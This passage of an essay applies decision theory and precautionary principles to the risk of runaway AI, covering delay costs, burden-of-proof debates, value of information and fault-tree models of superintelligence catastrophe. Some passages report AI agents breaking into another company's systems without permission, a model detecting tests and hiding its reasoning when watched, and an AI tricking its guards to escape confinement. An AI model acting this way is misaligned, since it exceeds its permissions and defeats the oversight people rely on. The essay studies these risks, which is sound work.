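- A reckless rule accepts the last ticket. It will give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. This is very nearly what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- A timid rule refuses one of the trades. At some point it won't accept a slightly lower probability for any increase in the reward, however large.
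- A non-transitive rule approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. Someone who follows it can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

The simplest timid rule is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton set his threshold at roughly one in 2 quadrillion, while the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had set his at one in 10,000.

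The rule's results depend on how someone describes the outcomes. A 1% chance of catastrophe is well above Buffon's threshold, but a person could divide it into 1,000 slightly different catastrophes, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring the most extreme part of the whole range of outcomes rather than individual outcomes, except to break ties, but the repaired rule is still timid.

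It is also unclear which probability people should compare with the threshold. Suppose 1,000 researchers together lower the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. On average, each makes a difference of one in a million. If each applied Buffon's threshold to their own contribution, none would take part, even though the project as a whole is well worth doing. It seems better to apply the threshold to the project. According to a forum summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that concern for the distant future can still be justified even if people discount small probabilities.

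A second kind of timid rule puts an upper limit on value. If a trillion happy lives are nearly as good as anything can be, the mugger can't offer much more. But then if enough people had lived well in other galaxies long ago, the universe would already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. They are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it.

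Hayden Wilkinson accepted fanaticism in a 2022 paper, largely because he thought rejecting it led to problems of this kind. But fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless rules favour any chance of an infinite reward, however small, over any finite good. A government that followed such a rule might have to spend its budget on whichever religion was most likely to be right about heaven. They add that people who maximise expected value when they are unsure about ethics become reckless themselves if they give recklessness any chance of being correct.

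None of these answers is comfortable, and philosophers haven't settled on one. For public decisions, ignoring one-in-a-quadrillion chances seems the least bad, since a government that didn't could be manipulated by anyone with a good enough story. But this dispute matters much less for AI than people often assume, because a 1% risk would be 20 trillion times Monton's threshold and 100 times Buffon's.

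### What delay would cost

Reducing the risk takes money, and if it means slowing AI down, it also delays any benefits AI would bring. Bostrom made an extreme version of this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that every second of delay in settling space loses at least 10¹⁴ potential lives. Yet he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The resources in space will last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

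That conclusion depends on caring about future people as much as present ones. For people alive now, even a short delay could mean many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the most favourable case for speed, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives overall only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. These figures count deaths rather than years of life, so they overstate the harm of delay if most of the people AI would save are old and would live only a few more years.

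In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. His later model shows why longer lives matter much more than wealth. In it, a typical American values a year of life at about 4.5 times a year's consumption. Extra money matters less as people get richer, so unlimited wealth would raise that only to 5.5, and people should accept at most an 18% chance of death to get it. To double their remaining years, they could accept up to 50%.

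These figures come only from comparing having AI with never having it. A person who would accept an 18% risk to become rich should prefer to become rich three years later at a 10% risk. A forum post that summarises and extends *The AI Dilemma* adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI, and its author finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks. The benefits lost to delay are a good reason to avoid a pause that achieves nothing, but they give little reason to skip safety research that can be done while AI development continues.

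### Whether the case needs astronomical stakes

If the risk is at least 1% and the money would reduce it even modestly, the ordinary value of American lives is enough to justify spending billions of dollars on AI safety. The argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on counting people not yet born. A critic of this spending should therefore argue that the risk is far below 1% or that nobody knows how to reduce it. The second objection seems more promising, because Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points and Jones's α are both guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk.

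Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might build underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon slightly risky work, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and also to spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

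Shulman and Thornley believe this approach would reduce existential risk almost as much, because the best measures are cheap enough to pass the ordinary test and each further measure adds less. That is plausible for pandemics, but it could be wrong for AI if research helps little and only a long and costly halt works. Whether to accept a halt of several decades could then depend on how much future people count, since many people now alive would die before seeing any benefit.

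## Precaution when the probability is unknown

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, but some people reject every published probability of an AI catastrophe as guesswork, even when it is given as a range such as 1% to 30%. They still have to decide what to do about AI, since carrying on as before is also a decision.

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities, and under ignorance they don't know all the outcomes either. The best-known advice for uncertainty and ignorance is the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases like asbestos, in which regulators often ignored warnings because the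 harm was unproven, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

### A rule with three blanks

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure: if an activity poses a certain kind of threat, and the evidence for the threat meets a certain standard, then people should respond in a certain way. Two well-known versions are Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed on at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998. They differ in the threat, the standard of evidence and the response they specify.

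| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Scientists may not have fully established some causes and effects |
| Response | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make whoever proposes the activity bear the burden of proof |

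If governments applied the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle to AI, they couldn't refuse to fund safety research just because nobody had proved that runaway AI was possible. They could still refuse because the research cost too much or wouldn't work.

The Wingspread statement requires much more. A company would have to show that its next model was safe, through an open and democratic process that also considered not building it. The statement also omits the words "serious or irreversible", so taken literally it would cover lesser harms, such as a chatbot's bad diet advice.

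### Choosing the best worst case

Neither statement explains how to choose between precautions. The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. On its own, it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 if they go well and 5 if they go badly. Maximin picks the first, giving up 8 points in the good case to gain 1 in the bad.

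The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin makes sense under four conditions, which he based on the work of John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely unreliable.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance, where people give up a little money to avoid ruin. Runaway AI is a less clear case.

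Estimates of the risk are unreliable, since worried forecasters and sceptics stayed far apart even after weeks of discussion. But anyone who accepts that the risk is at least 1% can still reason from expected loss. They might also have another reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by risk-avoidance than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known, so better forecasts wouldn't make a risk-avoidant person less cautious. Such a person might value a coin toss between 0 and 100 points at only 30 points.

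Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but maximin also requires an alternative that rules it out. If one company stops and a careless rival builds the same system, the worst case is still extinction, so maximin gives the company no reason to stop. This holds even if stopping would cut the chance of extinction from 30% to 3%, because maximin doesn't take probabilities into account. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt that everyone obeys much more strongly than it supports one company slowing down.

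The condition about gains is the most disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the promise of AI, but the gains would still matter to patients with such diseases.

The economist Jonathan Aldred replies to this kind of worry by reading Gardiner's condition as met whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. That seems too strong, since people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. It is more useful to ask what people would lose from a particular delay. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could keep using the existing ones, which could still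 transform science and medicine. So Gardiner's condition is fairly plausible for a short delay, but not for a permanent ban.

### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle, under which nobody may act until they have ruled out serious harm, forbids everything, including precaution. It would forbid both developing AI and delaying it, because continued development might cause a catastrophe, and delay might let people die of diseases that AI would have cured or let a dictatorship build it first.

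Even rules designed for caution can lead to different conclusions about which option is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate. The treatment would do some harm to animals that drink from the lake, and scientists disagree about whether it would work.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
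| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because its worst result is −12, while the worst result of treating the lake is −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances. Under this rule, treating the lake is better, because it could leave people at most 5 points worse off than the best choice, while doing nothing could leave them 7 points worse off.

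Slowing AI down has the same structure. If people give up the benefits of faster progress and the catastrophe happens anyway, they end up worse off than if they had not tried, so maximin can count against trying. Minimax regret supports trying if the loss a slowdown might prevent is large enough. This seems a serious weakness in maximin, since few precautions are certain to work.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a good answer to Sunstein. He requires precautions to be proportionate, which includes consistency, meaning that a version of the principle can't recommend a measure it also forbids. Suppose a version requires us to prevent any extinction that could happen by a credible mechanism. It can recommend delaying AI if the delay would only slow economic growth, but not if the delay could credibly lead to a war that killed everyone. If several measures pass this test, Steel says to choose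 the least costly one that works.

This test lets people act, but requires them to investigate the dangers of delay as carefully as the dangers of AI. Better security against the theft of AI models is easy to justify. A long halt in only one country is much harder to justify, because its effects depend heavily on what rival countries would do.

### Whether the principle contradicts itself

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to have proved that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) explains that the versions Peterson considered conflict with other important principles of rational choice.

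A precautionary rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome is incompatible with most theories of choice. Those theories allow a big enough benefit to make up for a small enough extra risk, a trade people accept whenever they drive to see a friend, but the rule never allows it.

If no benefit could justify even a tiny extra risk of extinction, people would have to give up all other progress to reduce that risk from one in a trillion to slightly less. A supporter of the precautionary principle could more reasonably apply it only where nobody can compare the probabilities, as Gardiner proposed. The simple example would then apply to fewer cases, although this restriction doesn't prove that every such rule is coherent. Stewart counts maximin and minimax regret as other forms of the principle, and each has to be judged separately.

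Another option is to use the principle as a guide to how much evidence officials need before they take a threat seriously, rather than as a complete decision rule. Peterson himself later interpreted it this way. On that view, the principle could put AI on a government's agenda without requiring it to ban anything.

### Imagined disasters and ruin

Manson pointed out that a rule requiring precaution whenever a catastrophe is possible defeats itself, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe that results from the precaution. For example, banning AI might doom humanity if only AI could have stopped some future plague.

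The usual reply is Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this. It is harder to say what counts as realistic when nobody can give a probability. David Resnik, a philosopher of science, suggests checking, among other things, whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence and has precedents.

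The risk of runaway AI meets these tests reasonably well. There is a mechanism for it, AI already speeds up some AI research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems without permission. The case no longer rests on speculation alone, though none of this shows that a system could permanently defeat humanity.

Sunstein also accepts a precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under his version, regulators may take special measures even when they can't reliably judge the probability, but they should consider the costs and check whether the measures would create catastrophic risks of their own. This is close to Steel's view and much more practical than the strict principle Sunstein attacked.

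Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and several colleagues defended a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 2014. They reserve it for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. If a gamble carries a 1% chance of ruin each round, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 rounds it is below 1%, and no amount of winnings can make up for ruin. Taleb and his colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an activity that could cause ruin.

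"The Precautionary Principle" is mainly about genetically modified crops, but runaway AI fits its description of ruin better, because software can copy itself across the world in hours. It is less clear that repeated risk would make ruin nearly certain, because people may only have to survive the arrival of superintelligence once.

### Whether a solution will arrive in time

A credible threat might not require delay if people can expect to solve it before it arrives. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) made this argument against Bostrom, who wanted to delay human-level AI until somebody worked out how to control it.

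Agar thinks controlling AI is more like building a better electric car battery than bringing a live Tyrannosaurus back from the past. In early 2016, nobody could build a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres, but engineers had good reason to think they would get there by continuing what they were doing. No one has any idea how to bring back the Tyrannosaurus.

He expects machines to become capable agents gradually. The first ones will be clumsy, so people will notice when they behave badly and correct them, much as parents correct a child. He grants that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill them. But he argues that this doesn't make such a decision likely, and that delaying AI would also delay the solution.

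The Hugging Face attack partly fits this picture, since people noticed it and contained the agents. But Agar expected programmers to rewrite the offending lines of code, and a trained neural network has no such lines. Bad behaviour has also become harder to notice. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers said someone was reading it.

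The battery comparison also leaves out the deadline. If a better battery arrives ten years late, drivers just have to recharge more often until then, but a way to control AI has to arrive before the first system that people can't correct. Agar's optimism, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, therefore depends on AI improving gradually.

Amodei agrees with part of Agar's argument. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks models had become good enough by 2026 for researchers to learn a lot about control from them. But he draws the opposite conclusion about delay, arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

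In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess calls for a much longer delay. He argues that a machine can't be both autonomous and under human control. Tight restrictions would make it fairly safe but less useful. If it were truly autonomous, it would eventually find ways around any safeguard, because finding new ways to reach its goals is part of being intelligent. He concludes that people should defer building such machines indefinitely, until they are "completely certain" the machines would do no harm.

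Nobody could meet Bess's demand for certainty. He also says people can't know what such a machine is like until they have built it, so his deferral amounts to a permanent ban. His choice between control and autonomy is too stark, since most people are autonomous and still obey rules they could break. His case for being cautious about machines nobody understands is stronger than his case for demanding certainty.

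### Who has to prove what

If nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe, the side with the burden of proof loses the argument. The calls to stop or slow AI in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in which side they give that burden to.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed it. One of them, Stuart Russell, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

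Russell is right that the statement would allow superintelligence eventually. But nobody would be allowed to build it while scientists still disagreed, so the burden of proof is on the developers. This is close to the Wingspread position, which also demands public involvement. Consensus is easier to reach than Bess's standard of complete certainty, but experts disagree so much about AI that consensus could still take decades.

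In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked for much less. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Companies could carry on in the meantime without having to prove anything. thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter is about preparing to act, which people can support even if they don't think it is time to slow down.

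Some of the letter's signatories had serious doubts about slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought a slowdown could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, similarly recommend "low-regret" measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The letter is therefore much closer to the Rio version of the precautionary principle than to the Wingspread version.

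Amodei's September essay takes a position somewhere in between. He wants companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, and to show outside evaluators what they are doing so that the evaluators can check. But he says this "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. Companies would not have to prove that superintelligence was safe before working towards it.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but calls for laws to limit the speed of development. Under the proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, though safety work could continue. They could then go ahead unless an agency extended the wait. Regulators could also block models that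 passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would put more of the burden on companies, but Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds.

Some critics consider even this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

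Opponents of a slowdown put the burden of proof on its supporters, and they have their own worst cases. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is more worried about the regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his objection that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut AI down, and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

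Steel's consistency requirement applies to these fears too. Anyone who wants proof that AI is dangerous before slowing it down should also want good evidence that slowing down would be disastrous. Trump's argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, because coming first is no protection otherwise. Le Pogam's worry doesn't depend on this, and it is a good reason to limit regulators' powers and let courts review their decisions.

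For now, the burden of proof falls mostly on people who want to stop a release. Rodriguez says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She notes that OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company that holds back alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A requirement that applied to all the companies would remove much of that pressure, but only if the countries where they work agreed to enforce it.

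## Mapping a risk before it arrives

Governments can pay for research into the danger without first settling who bears the burden of proof. Stopping AI would cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be imaginary, while the research costs some salaries and computer time. Its results can help people decide whether to do anything more expensive.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of being real, and if it is real, it will cause a loss of 1,000 unless someone guards against it. A guard that prevents the whole loss costs 60. Without the guard, the expected loss is 5% of 1,000, or 50, which is less than 60, so the guard isn't worth buying.

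Suppose a study can tell them for certain whether the hazard is real. They will build the guard only if it is, so they expect to pay 5% of 60, or 3. The study lowers their expected loss from 50 to 3, so it is worth up to 47. This amount is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people investigate first. A study that costs 20 is well worth doing here, even though a 5% risk is too small to justify building the guard without one.

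| Chance that the hazard is real | Best plan without a study | Expected cost without a study | Expected cost with one | Most that the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No guard | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1% | No guard | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 5% | No guard | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| 6% | Either | 60 | 3.6 | 56.4 |
| 30% | Guard | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 90% | Guard | 60 | 54 | 6 |

People who disagree sharply about the risk can still agree to pay for the study. Those who put the chance anywhere between 1% and 30%, the range that seemed defensible for AI, disagree about the guard, but all of them should be willing to spend at least 9.4 on the study.

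The numbers are made up, and a real study would make mistakes. If it raised the alarm for 80% of real hazards and 10% of imaginary ones, people would build the guard 13.5% of the time. The expected cost would be 8.1 for the guard and 10 for missed hazards, so the study would be worth about 32. A study that could only move the probability from 5% to 4% or 5.5% would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision not to build the guard.

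The study would also be worth nothing if it came too late. If the guard takes five years to build and the study finishes four years before the hazard arrives, people will know about the hazard but won't have time to finish the guard. If the chance that the study finishes in time is q, the study is worth 47q.

Research can also make the guard cheaper. If it cut the price from 60 to 20, people would build the guard at once and save 30 on average, even if they learned nothing more about the probability. Much AI safety research has this aim.

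### When to start

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

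To deal with this problem, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct once they found a mistake. He didn't think better forecasts would solve it. For AI, his advice favours reporting rules and tested ways to pause a project over permanent bans, and counts against depending on a system that nobody could switch off.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that distant threats are hard to see clearly, so someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

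But some work is worth more when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, and people who gain skills and influence early have longer to use them. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, although he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building the field. He made an exception for early research into whether a risk was credible, because people need that to choose a direction.

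He later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours early technical work. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will matter more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives early, when only 10 people have worked on it, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, when 1,000 have. If the value of adding one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working, it is 100 times as large in the early case. Weighted by probability, preparing for the early case is then about 11 times as valuable as preparing for the late one.

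This argument looks stronger now. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Ord relied on this survey, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years later, the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, people who postponed technical work until the 2030s would have started too late.

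### Drawing the map

Engineers often study rare disasters with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce an unwanted outcome. Analysts have used fault trees for nuclear power stations, where they need to estimate the risk of a meltdown before enough have happened to calculate an average rate.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for superintelligence. It has two main branches. In one, an AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. In the other, it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Each branch has three conditions:

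- The AI gains control if such self-improvement is possible, people build a "seed AI" that can start it, and containment fails.
- It causes a catastrophe if people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

All six conditions must hold, so an AND gate joins them and their probabilities multiply, as in Carlsmith's estimate. Further down, OR gates join alternatives. For example, a seed AI could be a new design or a whole brain emulation, and either would be enough. If two alternatives are independent and have probabilities a and b, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

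Barrett and Baum marked five places where people could intervene.

| Intervention | What it acts on | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky projects | Whether anyone builds a seed AI, and whether its developers try to contain it | They can misjudge projects, or miss secret and foreign ones |
| Support for safety research | Whether people manage to give the AI safe goals | People have to know which research lowers the risk |
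| Enhancement of human abilities | Whether people can keep up with a slow takeoff | The technology may arrive after the AI |
| Confinement of the AI | Whether it escapes | It might trick its guards or pretend to malfunction |
| Use of some AIs to restrain others | Whether it escapes | The AIs doing the restraining need suitable goals too |

They gave none of these events a probability because they thought doing so rigorously would take a lot more research. The tree therefore can't show how likely the catastrophe is or which intervention would be the best value.

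A risk map can still show how each intervention would change the total risk. If review boards cut the chance that anyone builds a seed AI by a fifth, they cut the total risk by a fifth, as long as the other five probabilities stay the same. Blocking one of several routes to a seed AI may achieve very little. If new designs have an 80% chance of producing one and emulation has a 5% chance, a perfect ban on emulation lowers the combined chance only from 81% to 80%.

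The way a fault tree combines possible failures can matter more than the probability assigned to each one. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before self-improvement starts, such as stable goals and openness to later correction. They don't know whether one of these would be enough or whether developers need all four. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one is enough, the chance of overall failure is 6%, but if developers need all four, it is 94%. They are right to leave this part of the tree undecided, because better estimates for each measure wouldn't show how many are needed.

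The companion paper *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017) suggests how to fill in the missing numbers. AI experts could decide which steps belong in the tree, and forecasting specialists could estimate how long such steps usually take. The tree should also include intermediate steps so that people can check the forecasts along the way. The paper warns against simply averaging the estimates of experts who disagree because their basic assumptions differ, since that would hide the disagreement people most need to investigate.

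*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers a much wider range of risks in less depth. It models six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between countries. For each one, Chin describes a hazard, an event that releases it and the consequences. In the model of gradual loss of control, AI with general abilities displaces human workers, who then lose their autonomy.

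This fills a gap in the older tree, which leaves out catastrophes that don't involve a rogue superintelligence. Chin also notices that the best place to intervene depends on the scenario. Developers might halt work on a system that could suddenly take over, but nobody wants to prevent AI from becoming useful, so measures against gradual loss of control mostly have to come later. Each of his maps follows only one scenario, though, so someone could block every step on it and still face the same danger by another route. His chain for sudden loss of control comes from a fictional story, and he gives no probabilities.

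### Physicists and astronomers who checked first

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Their early calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why in a 1946 Los Alamos report. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heated air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions produced.

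*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* overestimated the danger wherever data were lacking, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Even so, it found that energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of at least 1.6. The margin was smallest at temperatures of over 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce throughout a large enough volume of air. The report still called further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

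The question of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere resembles the one about self-improving AI, since both concern whether a process produces enough to keep itself going. But Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate an upper limit on the reaction from well-understood physics, whereas estimates of r, the returns to software research, fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Their formal report also came a year after the first nuclear test, so only the earlier calculations could have given anyone reason to stop it. And physicists did not always get such calculations right. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

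Particle colliders raised a similar fear. After an article about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State appeared in March 1999, Scientific American was "inundated" with worried letters from readers, according to the magazine's *The Safety of Strangelets*. One worry was that the collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. *Review of speculative 'disaster scenarios' at RHIC*, by four physicists, identified four conditions that would all be necessary for this to happen and found each unlikely. The physicists also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray impacts.

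Physicists at the European laboratory CERN later reviewed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger machine, in much the same way. They estimated that cosmic rays had already produced at least as many comparable collisions on Earth as 100,000 LHC research programmes would.

The physicist Adrian Kent thought the people reassuring the public had set too low a standard. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he took one published limit on the risk, a chance of at most 2 in 100 million, and multiplied it by the world's population of 6 billion to get up to 120 expected deaths. The RHIC reviewers' most cautious limit allowed for up to 60,000. He calculated that to be consistent with the usual rules on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

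These were upper limits, not estimates, so Kent hadn't shown that the collider would kill anyone. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he described ways the evidence from cosmic rays could mislead, but said these problems didn't affect the theoretical arguments. His criticism is still good, because calling a disaster "very unlikely" isn't reassuring until somebody says how unlikely it is and compares that with what is at stake. Even then, the limit is only as reliable as the argument behind it, as Ord and colleagues showed.

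AI companies also assess the dangers of projects they want to continue, so Kent's demand for an explicit standard applies to them. But nothing like an advanced AI system has occurred in nature, so there is no reassuring evidence comparable to the Moon's survival. The collider reviewers could also describe the whole experiment before it began, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

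Asteroids are the clearest success for mapping. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that target a few years late. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of being hit by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one. The survey lowered the estimate twentyfold without deflecting any asteroids, because astronomers found most of the large ones and saw that none of those was on course to hit Earth.

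The survey also shows the limits of mapping. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* notes that no known method could deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. Finding such an asteroid would help only if people had time to invent a method or prepare to survive the impact. AI is much harder to survey than asteroids, whose paths are predictable for decades and don't change when observed. Companies release new models every few months, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

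### Objections to starting early

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take. He also called the Mars comparison misleading because companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI. He likened this to planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

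Russell is right that when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. His asteroid analogy makes the case look easier to make than it was, because astronomers would know the asteroid was coming, while in 2019 nobody knew that superintelligence was coming. The value-of-information example accounts for this uncertainty better, since a study can be worth paying for even when the hazard is probably not real.

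A more serious objection is that early researchers prepare for the wrong machines. Their record is mixed.

| Early claim | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement might start with an AI that is weak in most respects but good at coding and AI research (a possibility in Barrett and Baum's tree) | Fairly close, since AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies but still has many weaknesses |
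| Whole brain emulation is one of two main kinds of seed AI (Barrett and Baum) | Nobody has emulated a human brain |
| Developers might prove mathematically that an AI's goals are safe before launching it (one of two main approaches in Barrett and Baum) | Companies release models without such proofs and shape their behaviour through training, which is closer to the other approach |
| AI systems pursue a fixed objective that people specify (Russell) | A poor description of language models, whose goals, if they have any, come from training |
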